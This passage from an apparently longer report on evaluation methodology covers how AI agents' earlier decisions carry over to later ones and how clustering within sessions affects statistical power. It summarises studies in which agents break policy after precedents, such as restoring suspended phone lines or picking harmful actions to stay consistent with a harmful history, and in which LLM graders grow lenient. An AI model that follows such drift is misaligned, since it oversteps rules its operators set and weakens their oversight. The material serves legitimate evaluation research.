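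*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found carry-over in a task with no rule to break. The researchers gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested at this stage, got through 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

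Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the session went on, which could have been because the context grew or because it contained mistakes. To separate these explanations, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

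With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Smaller models lost some accuracy even with an error-free history. Telling models to check their earlier answers did not reliably prevent self-conditioning, but removing older turns from the context reduced it.

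Evidence from more realistic agent tasks is suggestive at best. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed sessions and judged that a pattern like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household test ALFWorld. But an agent that repeats a mistake may have misunderstood the task from the start, and notes on a finished session can't rule that out.

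Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, did much better on the running total. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

Later work shows that reasoning doesn't always prevent carry-over. The main experiments on correct precedents ran with reasoning off, but the researchers also tested four models with it on, in a simulated telephone company where the agent must not restore a suspended line after its contract has ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke this rule in 18 of 384 sessions after an unrelated permitted change and in 237 of 384 after correctly restoring a similar line. Qwen3.5-9B's violations rose much less, from 2 to 19 of 768. A difference between the tasks could explain the conflict with Sinha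 and colleagues. A model can redo a sum without consulting its earlier answers, but an agent applying a loosely stated rule may treat its earlier decisions as evidence of what the rule means.

Carry-over also varies widely between models and with the wording of the instructions. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which the record already showed three harmful actions, then asked each model to choose the next action from two safe and two harmful ones. Reasoning was off wherever the provider allowed it. With a neutral instruction, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful action. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of scenarios, but only 47% when the options appeared in other orders. The study did not test the neutral instruction with a harmless record, so some of that 76% may reflect a general tendency rather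 than carry-over.

Four models had made no harmful choices, but with one added sentence instructing them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they made harmful choices 91% to 98% of the time. With the same sentence and three safe actions in the record, no model exceeded 8%. A refund policy instructing the agent to treat customers consistently might therefore strengthen carry-over in every session.

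### Grading errors that run through a transcript

Suppose model A's decisions are independent. It approves 10% of forbidden requests and passes another 40% to a human, which the grading rule permits. The grader is a language model that reads the whole transcript, and in one session out of ten it misclassifies every handover as a violation. It records violations on 50% of the requests in those sessions and on 10% in the others. The overall recorded rate is 14%, and the recorded decisions have an ICC of 0.12, although model A's actual decisions are uncorrelated.

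The refund evaluation avoids this by having a program read the payment log. Many behaviours leave no such log, so the tester usually needs a language model as grader, which can itself be subject to carry-over. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three models to check worked mathematics solutions that people had already verified as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. In some conditions, the context already contained an exchange in which the model had checked a solution to a different problem and then been asked to repair it. In a control condition, it contained an exchange of the same length about something other than checking.

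The checking exchange lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all three models and all five wordings of the instruction. The models had mainly become more reluctant to report errors. They did not detectably improve at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, although the test for that was less sensitive. With reasoning on, the two models tested made far fewer false alarms, but the checking exchange still reduced them by just under a fifth relative to each model's own baseline. However, false alarms rose slightly in one model that the researchers had excluded because it responded too little to changes of framing.

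If a tester grades one transcript after another in a single conversation, the grader may become more lenient as it goes. It would then judge all ten decisions in an early transcript more strictly than all ten in a late one, which produces correlation within sessions. This would also bias the comparison if the tester graded all of model A's transcripts before model B's. Starting a new conversation for each transcript prevents both problems. Starting one for each decision also prevents the verdict on one request from influencing the next, but the grader may then lack information from earlier in the session.

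Some transcripts are also harder to grade than others. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) cites an analysis of three automatic judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes that experts had identified in the shortest third of sessions, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. The judges were grading whole sessions, and length may not have caused the difference. If the same happens with individual decisions, grading errors will be concentrated in long transcripts.

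Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority can make this worse. If a judge marks a particular successful session as a success 30% of the time, the majority of three independent calls will do so only 22% of the time. A second judge may not help much, because the judges in that analysis tended to make the same errors, even among sessions of similar length. Ameur and colleagues recommend having people grade a random sample of sessions and using the results to correct the automatic grades. In their simulations, this kept the bias in each agent's success rate below 0.3 percentage points.

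### The same data from different causes

The misread-policy and carry-over examples both gave a 32.5% chance of a second approval after a first and a 7.5% chance after a refusal, so these probabilities alone can't distinguish the two causes. Economists met the same problem in employment data. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. This could be because people differ in lasting ways that affect their chances of a job, or because unemployment itself harms those chances. James Heckman, in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), named the first explanation heterogeneity and the second state dependence, and warned that unmeasured differences between people can look like an effect of past unemployment. In an agent session, a shared cause that varies between sessions is heterogeneity, and carry-over is state dependence.

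The two can match exactly over a whole session of ten requests. Imagine that the agent keeps a score of 0.3 for approving and 2.7 for refusing, and that each decision adds 1 to the score of the option it chose. The probability of approval is the approval score divided by the total:

- for the first request, 0.3 / 3 = 10%
- after one approval, 1.3 / 4 = 32.5%
- after one refusal, 0.3 / 4 = 7.5%
- after two approvals, 2.3 / 5 = 46%

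This is pure carry-over, and statisticians call it a Pólya urn. A second agent could have no carry-over but a fixed approval rate in each session. If that rate varies between sessions according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 2.7, most sessions have a rate near zero and a few have a high one. The two agents then produce every possible sequence of ten decisions with exactly the same probability, so they could not be distinguished from any number of ordinary sessions. For example, both finish 61% of sessions without a violation, compared with 35% for an agent that makes independent decisions at the same overall rate of 10%.

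If a fix to the shop's software blocked the first approval and the record showed a refusal, the agent with carry-over would approve fewer of the later requests, while the agent with fixed session rates would approve them at the same rate as before.

### Tests that separate the sources

Ordinary sessions can't settle the question, so the tester has to change something, and the easiest change is to shuffle the requests into a different order for each session. If a shared cause is the only source of correlation, the approval rate for a given request won't depend on which requests came before it, but with carry-over it will, provided that the requests differ. For example, if the tester knows that the agent nearly always approves request A, they can compare the approval rate for request B when it comes after A with the rate when it comes before. If all the requests are equally tempting, the two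 imaginary agents will still look identical after shuffling.

Fifty sessions would split into about 25 for each order. By the rough normal approximation used earlier, that gives power of about 0.99 to detect an effect as large as Nemotron-3.5's, but only about 0.19 for an effect like granite-4.2-8B's. Paired queues that differ in a single earlier item, as in the experiments on correct precedents, use sessions more efficiently because every pair contributes to the comparison.

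Editing the history is a more direct test. The tester takes a session in which the agent approved request 3, changes the approval to a refusal, and reruns the agent at request 7 with everything else unchanged. The policy, the plan and the agent's reading of them stay the same, so if the approval rate at request 7 changes, the edited decision caused it. Because the decisions on requests 4 to 6 also stay as recorded, this measures only the direct influence of the decision on request 3. Rerunning the agent from request 4 would also include any indirect influence through the decisions on requests 4 to 6.

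*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives a clear example of an earlier error carrying over into later decisions. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, had to number each record it processed, and it never miscounted without interference. After step 100, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's own past lines. In all 20 sessions, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 sessions. However, the model was instructed to count on from its previous line, so the carry-over was partly built into the task.

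An edited record can also contradict the text around it. If the agent wrote "this customer qualifies" and the edited record shows a refusal, the model may react to the inconsistency. The tester should delete or rewrite the stated reason along with the action, and make a similar edit to an unrelated item as a control.

A tester can measure the effect of the shared causes alone by saving the session after the agent has read the policy and made its plan, then starting ten copies from that point and giving each copy one forbidden request. The copies share a plan and a reading of the policy, but none contains another's decisions. If decisions from the copies are as strongly correlated as decisions in an ordinary session, carry-over from earlier decisions probably adds little to the correlation.

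Giving the agent a fresh context for each decision goes further and brings the decisions much closer to independence. The agent reads the policy again for each request, so a misreading, a plan, a suspicion of being tested or an approval on one request doesn't affect the other nine. But the tester still can't tell which source caused the correlation, because a fresh context removes both the carry-over and the shared causes that arise during the session.

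Using a fresh session for each request also does not remove the differences between requests. In a study of correct precedents, Qwen3.5-4B received each restricted item ten times, always in a fresh session with a look-alike earlier in the queue. If every item had a 30% chance of release on each attempt, the model would release 97% of items at least once. On a new set of items, it released only 45% at least once. The model must have released some items repeatedly and others hardly ever, so repeating one request in ten fresh sessions gives much less information than sending ten different requests.

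A fresh context removes the agent's memory of its earlier decisions, but it is also shorter. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra material in the context makes reasoning models less likely to check their own work, so an agent may be more careful in a fresh context simply because the context is short. A tester can check for this by filling the fresh context with unrelated material of the same length as the missing history, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri did for graders.

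The clearest sign that a fresh context alters behaviour comes from a safeguard tested in a study of correct precedents. The safeguard let a release go ahead only if the same model, shown the item in a fresh context, also judged it permitted. This removed the entire effect of the look-alike in Qwen3.5-4B and none of it in granite-4.2-8B. It also made the agents ask the user about ordinary items more often.

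Whether the loss of realism matters depends on how people will use the agent. If the shop starts a new session for every customer, fresh contexts are more realistic than a queue of thirty requests. If the agent works through a long queue, a test with fresh contexts misses failures that occur only because of the session's history. Qwen3.5-9B released the restricted item in 1 of 192 sessions when nothing similar came before it. A tester who saw only those sessions would not have expected the 45 violations in 192 sessions after a single correct approval.

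## How much information extra decisions add

In the refund example, the 500 graded decisions per model carry as much information as 500 independent decisions if the intraclass correlation ρ is 0, but only as much as 50 if ρ is 1. A formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number for values of ρ in between.

### The variance of a violation rate

Score each decision 1 if it is a violation and 0 if it isn't. A decision with violation probability p has variance p(1 − p). Two decisions from the same session also have a covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, and by the definition of correlation it equals ρp(1 − p). To get the variance of the number of violations in a session of m decisions, add the m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances (each pair counts twice):

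mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the sessions are independent, the total number of violations in n sessions has n times this variance. The decision-level rate is that total divided by nm, which divides the variance by (nm)²:

Var(rate) = p(1 − p)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the textbook variance for nm independent decisions. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term Leslie Kish introduced in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Survey researchers often interview several households in one block to save travel, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so each extra interview in the block adds less information than one elsewhere would. *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) derives a more general version that also covers unequal weights. The derivation uses the same assumption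 as here, that every pair in a cluster has the same covariance.

Medical researchers use the same factor to plan cluster randomised trials, in which whole clinics or villages receive a treatment together. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) describes the ICC as the proportion of variance between clusters. Here, each session is a cluster. In the misread-policy example, model A's approval probability is 55% in a tenth of sessions and 5% in the rest. The variance of that probability between sessions is 0.0225, a quarter of the total variance of individual decisions (0.09), so ρ is again 0.25.

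Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large, because the number of pairs within a cluster grows roughly with the square of its size, m. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analysed MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the differences between their scores had an ICC of 0.036 within subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, this gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed to separate the two models from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. With ten decisions per session, the same ICC would give a design effect of 1.3.

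### Fifty sessions of ten decisions

The effective sample size is the number of independent decisions that would give the same precision. It equals the total number of decisions, nm, divided by the design effect. In the refund example, the tester can use it as the sample size in the power calculation for independent decisions. The table shows the resulting power for 50 sessions of ten decisions per model, with true rates of 10% and 20%.

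| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size per model | Standard error of the difference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 500 | 2.2 points | above 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 345 | 2.7 points | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 3.70 | 135 | 4.3 points | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 8.20 | 61 | 6.4 points | 0.35 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 50 | 7.1 points | 0.29 |

At ρ = 0.05, grading ten decisions per session instead of one raises the power of the same 50 sessions from 0.29 to 0.96. At ρ = 0.3, power more than doubles but remains below the usual target of 0.80. At ρ = 0.8, the nine extra decisions in each session together add about as much information as a fifth of one independent decision. These values of ρ are illustrations, and the tester has to estimate the real one from data.

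The calculation uses the same ρ for both models, but their values may differ. If ρ is 0.05 for model A and 0.3 for model B, the tester can calculate each model's variance with its own ρ, which gives a power of 0.75.

Ignoring the correlation is worse than having too little power, because it produces false positives. Suppose the two models have the same violation rate and ρ is 0.3. A tester who treats all 500 decisions as independent will calculate a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3.7, or 1.92. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is then only 1.02 correct standard errors, and the observed difference will exceed it by chance in 31% of evaluations instead of 5%. The false-positive rate would be about 10% at ρ = 0.05 and 49% at ρ = 0.8.

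Errors of this size occur in ordinary benchmarks too. Evan Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. A nominal 95% interval that ignored them would contain the true score only about 48% of the time.

### The ceiling

The variance of the rate can also take this form:

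Var(rate) = p(1 − p)/n × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Grading more decisions per session shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The first stays at ρ because it comes from differences between sessions, and the number of sessions is still n. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of n/ρ. For 50 sessions, that ceiling is 1,000 independent decisions at ρ = 0.05, 167 at ρ = 0.3 and 62.5 at ρ = 0.8.

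With ρ at 0.3, most of the gain comes from the first few decisions.

| Sessions per model | Decisions per session | Effective sample size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 2 | 77 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 5 | 114 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 10 | 135 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 20 | 149 | 0.69 |
| 50 | unlimited | 167 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 270 | 0.91 |

Doubling the number of graded decisions by going from ten to twenty per session raises power by about 0.04, while doubling it by going from 50 sessions to 100 raises power by 0.27. The smallest detectable difference also shrinks little beyond ten decisions per session. With 50 sessions and a 10% baseline, model B's rate has to be about 32% for power of 0.80 with one decision per session, about 22% with ten, and about 21% with an unlimited number.

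Trial designers meet this ceiling when they can recruit more patients but not more clinics. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* (Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud, 2005) points out that enlarging a fixed number of clusters raises power only up to a maximum, a limit that doesn't apply when clusters can be added. In one example, a trial with 15 clusters in each arm aims to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation with power of 0.80. It needs 25 patients per cluster if the ICC is 0.02 and 98 if it is 0.05, but no number of patients per cluster is enough if it is 0.10.

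*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick way to check in advance whether adding observations to each cluster can achieve the target power. The number of clusters in each arm (here, sessions per model) must be larger than ρ times the sample size that independent observations would require. The refund comparison needs 196 independent decisions per model, and 196 × 0.3 is 58.8, so at ρ = 0.3 a tester with fewer than 59 sessions per model can't reach power of 0.80 by grading more decisions. At ρ = 0.8 the minimum is 157 sessions per model.

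Psychologists face the same choice between testing more people and giving each person more trials. In *Power Contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020) write the variance of the participants' average scores as the variance between people plus the variance within a person divided by the number of trials, which has the same form as the formula above. They reanalysed eight kinds of experiment, including a gambling task in which 504 people each made 100 choices between good and bad decks of cards. Raising the number of choices per person from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200. With 200 people, going from 40 choices to 100 added very little. Their variance estimates imply an ICC of about 0.09.

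Extra trials per person stop adding power sooner when people differ more from one another. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* concerns the McGurk effect, an illusion in which a speaker's lip movements change the syllable that a listener hears. Some people experience it nearly every time and others hardly ever. In the simulations, going from 10 trials per person to 1,000 had no effect on power. Detecting a 20-point difference between groups with power of 0.80 required 100 people with ten trials each, or 150 people with two.

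Asking a language model the same question repeatedly has the same limit. In Evan Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling more answers to each question then reduces the variance of the overall score by at most two thirds. The formula above gives the same limit, because the ICC between answers to one question is 1/3 in this example.

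### Counting violations or counting sessions

The tester could also compare the two models on the session-level rate, which is the share of sessions with at least one violation among the ten graded decisions. This comparison needs no design effect, because it uses one yes-or-no result from each independent session. But its power depends on how violations are spread across sessions, which p and ρ alone don't determine.

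The usual model for the spread is the beta-binomial. Each session draws its own violation probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, and then every decision in the session is a violation with that probability. The distribution's two parameters follow from p and ρ:

α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

With p = 10% and ρ = 0.25 they are 0.3 and 2.7, the values in the earlier example of an agent with a fixed approval rate in each session. The probability that a session of m decisions contains no violation is the product

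β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)

where each fraction is the chance of another correct decision after an unbroken run of them. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the session-level rate. The table compares the two tests for 50 sessions of ten decisions, using the normal approximation for both.

| ρ | Model A's sessions with a violation | Model B's sessions with a violation | Power, session-level rate | Power, decision-level rate |
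|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 89% | 0.85 | above 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 58% | 83% | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 68% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 36% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.35 |

At low correlation, the session-level test discards information because it counts a session with one violation the same as a session with three. Model A averages one violation per session and model B averages two. At ρ = 0.05, more than half of model A's sessions already contain a violation, so a worse model would differ mostly in its number of violations per session, which the test ignores.

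At higher correlation, violations cluster in fewer sessions and the violation count becomes noisier. At ρ = 0.3, about 7% of model A's sessions contain five or more violations, and those sessions account for 44% of all its violations. A sample of 50 sessions will include three or four of them on average, and two more than usual would raise model A's decision-level rate by over 2 percentage points. The session-level rate counts each of these sessions once, so it is much less sensitive to how many are in the sample. At ρ = 0.05, sessions with five or more violations make up only 1% of the total and account for 6% of the violations, so counting each session once removes little noise. The two tests are equally powerful at a ρ of about 0.2.

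The session-level test's small advantage at ρ = 0.3 isn't a good reason to prefer it, because the advantage depends on the beta distribution. At ρ = 0.25, the beta-binomial model gives the session-level test power of 0.73, against 0.70 for the decision-level test. Suppose instead that model A misreads the policy in one session out of ten, as before, and that model B misreads it in one out of five, approving 60% of forbidden requests in those sessions and 10% in the rest. The session-level test's power then rises to 0.78. But its power falls to 0.53 if model A approves 32.5% of forbidden requests in 31% of sessions, model B approves 40% in half of sessions, and both approve none in the rest. The decision-level rates and ρ are the same in all three cases, and the decision-level test's power stays at 0.70.

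The two tests also measure different things. Suppose both models approve 10% of forbidden requests, but ρ is 0.05 for one and 0.3 for the other. Their session-level rates are 58% and 36%, and a test on 50 sessions per model would find a significant difference about 60% of the time. The difference is real because the first model spreads its violations over more sessions, but it doesn't show that either model is more likely to approve a given request. The tester should choose the main rate before seeing the results, based on what the shop cares about. Running both tests and reporting whichever is significant would push the false-positive rate above 5%.

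### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that every session has the same number of graded decisions. When the numbers vary, long sessions contribute more to the pooled rate, and their decisions are also the most redundant. Rutterford and colleagues give a corrected design effect:

1 + [(1 + CV²)m̄ − 1]ρ

Here m̄ is the average number of decisions per session, and CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average. Adjusting for unequal cluster sizes, here the number of decisions per session, is recommended once CV exceeds 0.23. If half of the refund sessions contain 5 graded decisions and half contain 15, the average is still ten and CV is 0.5. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 4.45, compared with 3.7 if every session had ten decisions, and power falls from 0.64 to 0.56. The correction can't remove the bias that arises when sessions end at the first violation.

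The formula assumes that every pair of decisions is equally correlated, which is a more serious problem for long sessions. Rutterford and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for cluster trials, where the patients of a clinic have no natural order. An agent's decisions have an order, and the first may resemble the second more than it resembles the fortieth. The formula still gives the right variance if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs in the session, but that average then depends on the session's length, so a value measured in short sessions will be wrong for longer ones.

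Suppose neighbouring decisions have a correlation of 0.6, and each further step multiplies it by 0.6, so that it is 0.36 at two steps and 0.22 at three. In sessions of ten decisions, the average correlation over all pairs is 0.25 and the design effect is 3.25, the same as if every pair had a correlation of 0.25. In 50 sessions of 100 decisions, the fading correlation gives a design effect of 3.9, equivalent to about 1,270 independent decisions, whereas a constant correlation of 0.25 gives a design effect of 25.75, equivalent to 194. If the correlation fades to zero, there is no ceiling on the information that longer sessions can add, because decisions far enough apart are practically independent.

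That would make long sessions much more worthwhile, but a tester shouldn't count on it, because a misread policy or the influence of an earlier approval may not fade. If part of the correlation fades and part lasts, there is again a ceiling, equal to n divided by the lasting part.

Carry-over can also change the violation rate as the session goes on, so the rate over 40 requests may estimate a different quantity from the rate over ten, instead of estimating the same one more precisely. In the gambling task that Baker and colleagues reanalysed, people preferred the bad decks at first and learned to prefer the good ones. The researchers kept the choices in their original order and calculated the power to show that they differed from chance. Power was high over the first 40 choices, but adding more choices then reduced it almost to zero at around 60, because the early and late preferences cancelled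 out. It reached 0.80 again only at about 80 choices.

Practice also changes many effects in reaction-time experiments. For a fixed total number of trials, the standard theory favours more people with fewer trials each, but it assumes that the effect stays the same across trials. Jeff Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, tested this advice by drawing simulated studies from eight large sets of real data. More people with fewer trials gave higher power for 14 of 19 effects, about the same power for four and lower power for one. For instance, people recognise words faster than they reject non-words, but that gap shrank by about half over 100 trials, so long sessions reduced the average gap. The speed-up from seeing a related word first was close to zero after two trials and took 10 to 20 trials to reach full size, so very short sessions missed it.

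The gap between two models' violation rates could widen or narrow as the queue gets longer. If approving one forbidden refund makes model B more likely to approve the next but has no such effect on model A, the gap will widen. If both models drift towards approving everything, the gap will eventually close, and sessions of 40 requests could be worse at detecting it than sessions of ten. Plotting each model's violation rate against position in the queue will show whether either is happening.

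## Deciding how many sessions and how many decisions to run

With ten decisions per session, the refund evaluation needs about 38 sessions per model for power of 0.80 if ρ is 0.1, about 73 if it is 0.3 and about 108 if it is 0.5. The tester has to choose the number of sessions before knowing which value of ρ is right. The tester first decides the smallest difference worth detecting, then guesses ρ or estimates it from a pilot, and works out the cost of a session and of an added decision. The tester then checks the candidate plans by simulation before deciding how many sessions and decisions to run.

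### The smallest difference worth detecting

Suppose the shop would switch to the cheaper model B unless B's approval rate for forbidden refunds was at least 10 percentage points higher than model A's. The evaluation then has to detect a 10-point gap. If a 5-point gap would also stop the switch, then at ρ = 0.3 the tester needs about 253 sessions per model instead of 73.

Real differences between agents can be small compared with the variation between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six pairings of a coding agent and a model, running each 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that obeyed the task's data rules, the median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the six pairings' averages spanned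 0.0095. In comparisons of two agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

For power of 0.80, they use 16 × sd²/gap² runs per arm, where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the difference to be detected between arms. The 16 is double the 7.85 in the earlier sample-size formula, rounded up, because both arms contribute the same variance. That gives 21 runs per arm for the gap they observed between a larger and a smaller model, and 39 to 113 for gaps between agents. They chose these gaps after seeing the data, which makes the run counts optimistic. For a planned comparison, they advise basing the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

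Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve set-ups ten times on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst passes of a single set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable next word. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 passes per agent (4,500 sessions), and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 (18,000 sessions). Because all the passes used the same bugs, even this many sessions would show only which agent is better on those 500.

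Noise of this size also occurs outside coding benchmarks with pass-or-fail scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 experimental set-ups five times each and attributed about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between runs of the same set-up.

### What is known about ρ

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the ICC between graded decisions in one agent session. The closest evidence is in *CogArena*, which reports the correlation between neighbouring responses in sessions that ask for 16 to 200 responses. The median was near zero, but the 90th percentile was 0.75 and the maximum was 0.93. The correlation exceeded 0.3 in 23.5% of the tests of a proportion, compared with 1.6% for a program that pressed keys at random.

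This correlation can be near zero even when the ICC is high. In the misread-policy example, the approval rate varies only between sessions, so neighbouring decisions within a session are uncorrelated even though the ICC is 0.25. A low correlation from *CogArena* therefore doesn't justify planning with a low ρ.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured the same kind of correlation for 66 turn-by-turn scores in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. It averaged 0.057 for scores of how far the meaning moved since the previous turn, and 0.928 for running totals, which include every earlier turn. Grading "has the agent broken the rule so far?" at each request would raise the correlation in the same way, so each grade should cover only one request.

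Published ICCs were not measured on decisions grouped by agent session. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran models 64 times on each question from GAIA and from FRAMES, a test of combining facts from several documents. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied school math problems generated from shared templates and coding tasks drawn from shared repositories.

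Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real coding sessions from 205 repositories and measured, among other things, how far the agent departed from its stated plan. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave a personality questionnaire to groups of eight copies of one model before and after they talked to each other. The copies in control groups never talked.

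| What the ICC compares | ICC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one question | 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| Repeated ratings of one item by the same AI judge | 0.50 to 0.93 | *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* |
| Mathematics problems from one template | 0.74 | Qiu |
| Coding sessions in one repository | 0.082 to 0.155 | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |
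| Coding tasks from one repository | 0.037 | Qiu |
| Differences between two models' scores within one subject | −0.0003 to 0.036 | Kotawala |
| Copies of a model in one group | −0.079 to 0.129 | Zheng and colleagues |

Observations that share a question or a template are strongly correlated, while those that share only a subject or a repository are weakly correlated. Decisions in a refund session share a policy, a plan and a growing record but concern different customers, so their ρ plausibly lies between the two. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 seems sensible for planning. This range is a guess by analogy, and ρ could easily exceed it if the agent settles into one policy for the whole session.

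### Estimating ρ from a pilot

A tester can replace the guess with an estimate from a few pilot sessions. Let s_b² be the variance of the violation rate across sessions, and let s_w² be the average of r(1 − r) over the sessions, multiplied by m/(m − 1), where r is a session's own rate. Chance alone makes session rates differ by a variance of s_w²/m, so the tester subtracts that first:

v = s_b² − s_w²/m

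ρ ≈ v/(v + s_w²)

Suppose ten pilot sessions of ten decisions each contain 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5 violations. The estimated within-session correlation is 0.23, which means running about 61 sessions per model. If the last session had contained one violation instead of five, the estimate would have been 0.07 and the number of sessions needed would have fallen by about half, to about 32.

For normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

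(1 − ρ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] × √(2/[m(m − 1)(n − 1)])

With 15 pilot sessions and a true ρ of 0.3, the standard error of the estimated ρ is 0.10, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.5, no narrower than the guessed range. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 61 pilot sessions, nearly as many as the evaluation itself. The estimate is even less reliable when violations are rare. At a 10% violation rate and ρ = 0.3, about a third of 15-session pilots would include no session with five or more violations, and those are the sessions in which the correlation is visible. A pilot with no violations can't be used to estimate ρ.

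A small sample can give a misleadingly high ICC. The highest ICC that Zheng and colleagues report, 0.129, comes from five control groups of eight whose members never interacted. The true value there should be close to zero, but chance could easily produce 0.129 in a sample that small.

Some ICC estimators are also biased. Mustahsan and colleagues found that one model's estimated ICC on the hardest GAIA questions fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Their formula for the variance between questions doesn't subtract the part due to chance, which is largest when there are few runs.

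Qiu, citing a 2016 simulation study by Eldridge and colleagues, notes that pilots in medical research are also usually too small to estimate ρ well enough to size the main trial. Qiu mainly proposes using earlier results on the same test instead of a special pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of just three earlier submissions predicted how much the spread of scores would grow if a tester took 40 tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random. The median error was 1%, and 90% of the errors lay between −11% and +13%.

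When there are no earlier results, Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. A source is a template or repository, and corresponds to a session in this report. In the mathematics test, the errors in the pilot estimate ranged from −38% to +20% with six sources and from −11% to +16% with 15. The 15-source pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to help plan, so such a pilot is worth running only if the tester reuses the estimate many times.

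Last month's test of an older model on the same queue can therefore serve as a pilot for the refund evaluation, with no new sessions needed. But ρ depends on the model as well as the test. Qiu found that most values across the SWE-bench submissions lay between 0.007 and 0.073, a tenfold range, so the old model's ρ is only a starting estimate for the new model.

### The penalty for a wrong guess

A planner who assumes that ρ is 0.1 will run 38 sessions per model. If ρ is really 0.3, those sessions give power of 0.53 instead of 0.80 to detect a doubled violation rate.

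| Assumed ρ | Sessions per model | Power if ρ is 0.1 | Power if ρ is 0.3 | Power if ρ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 73 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 108 | above 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

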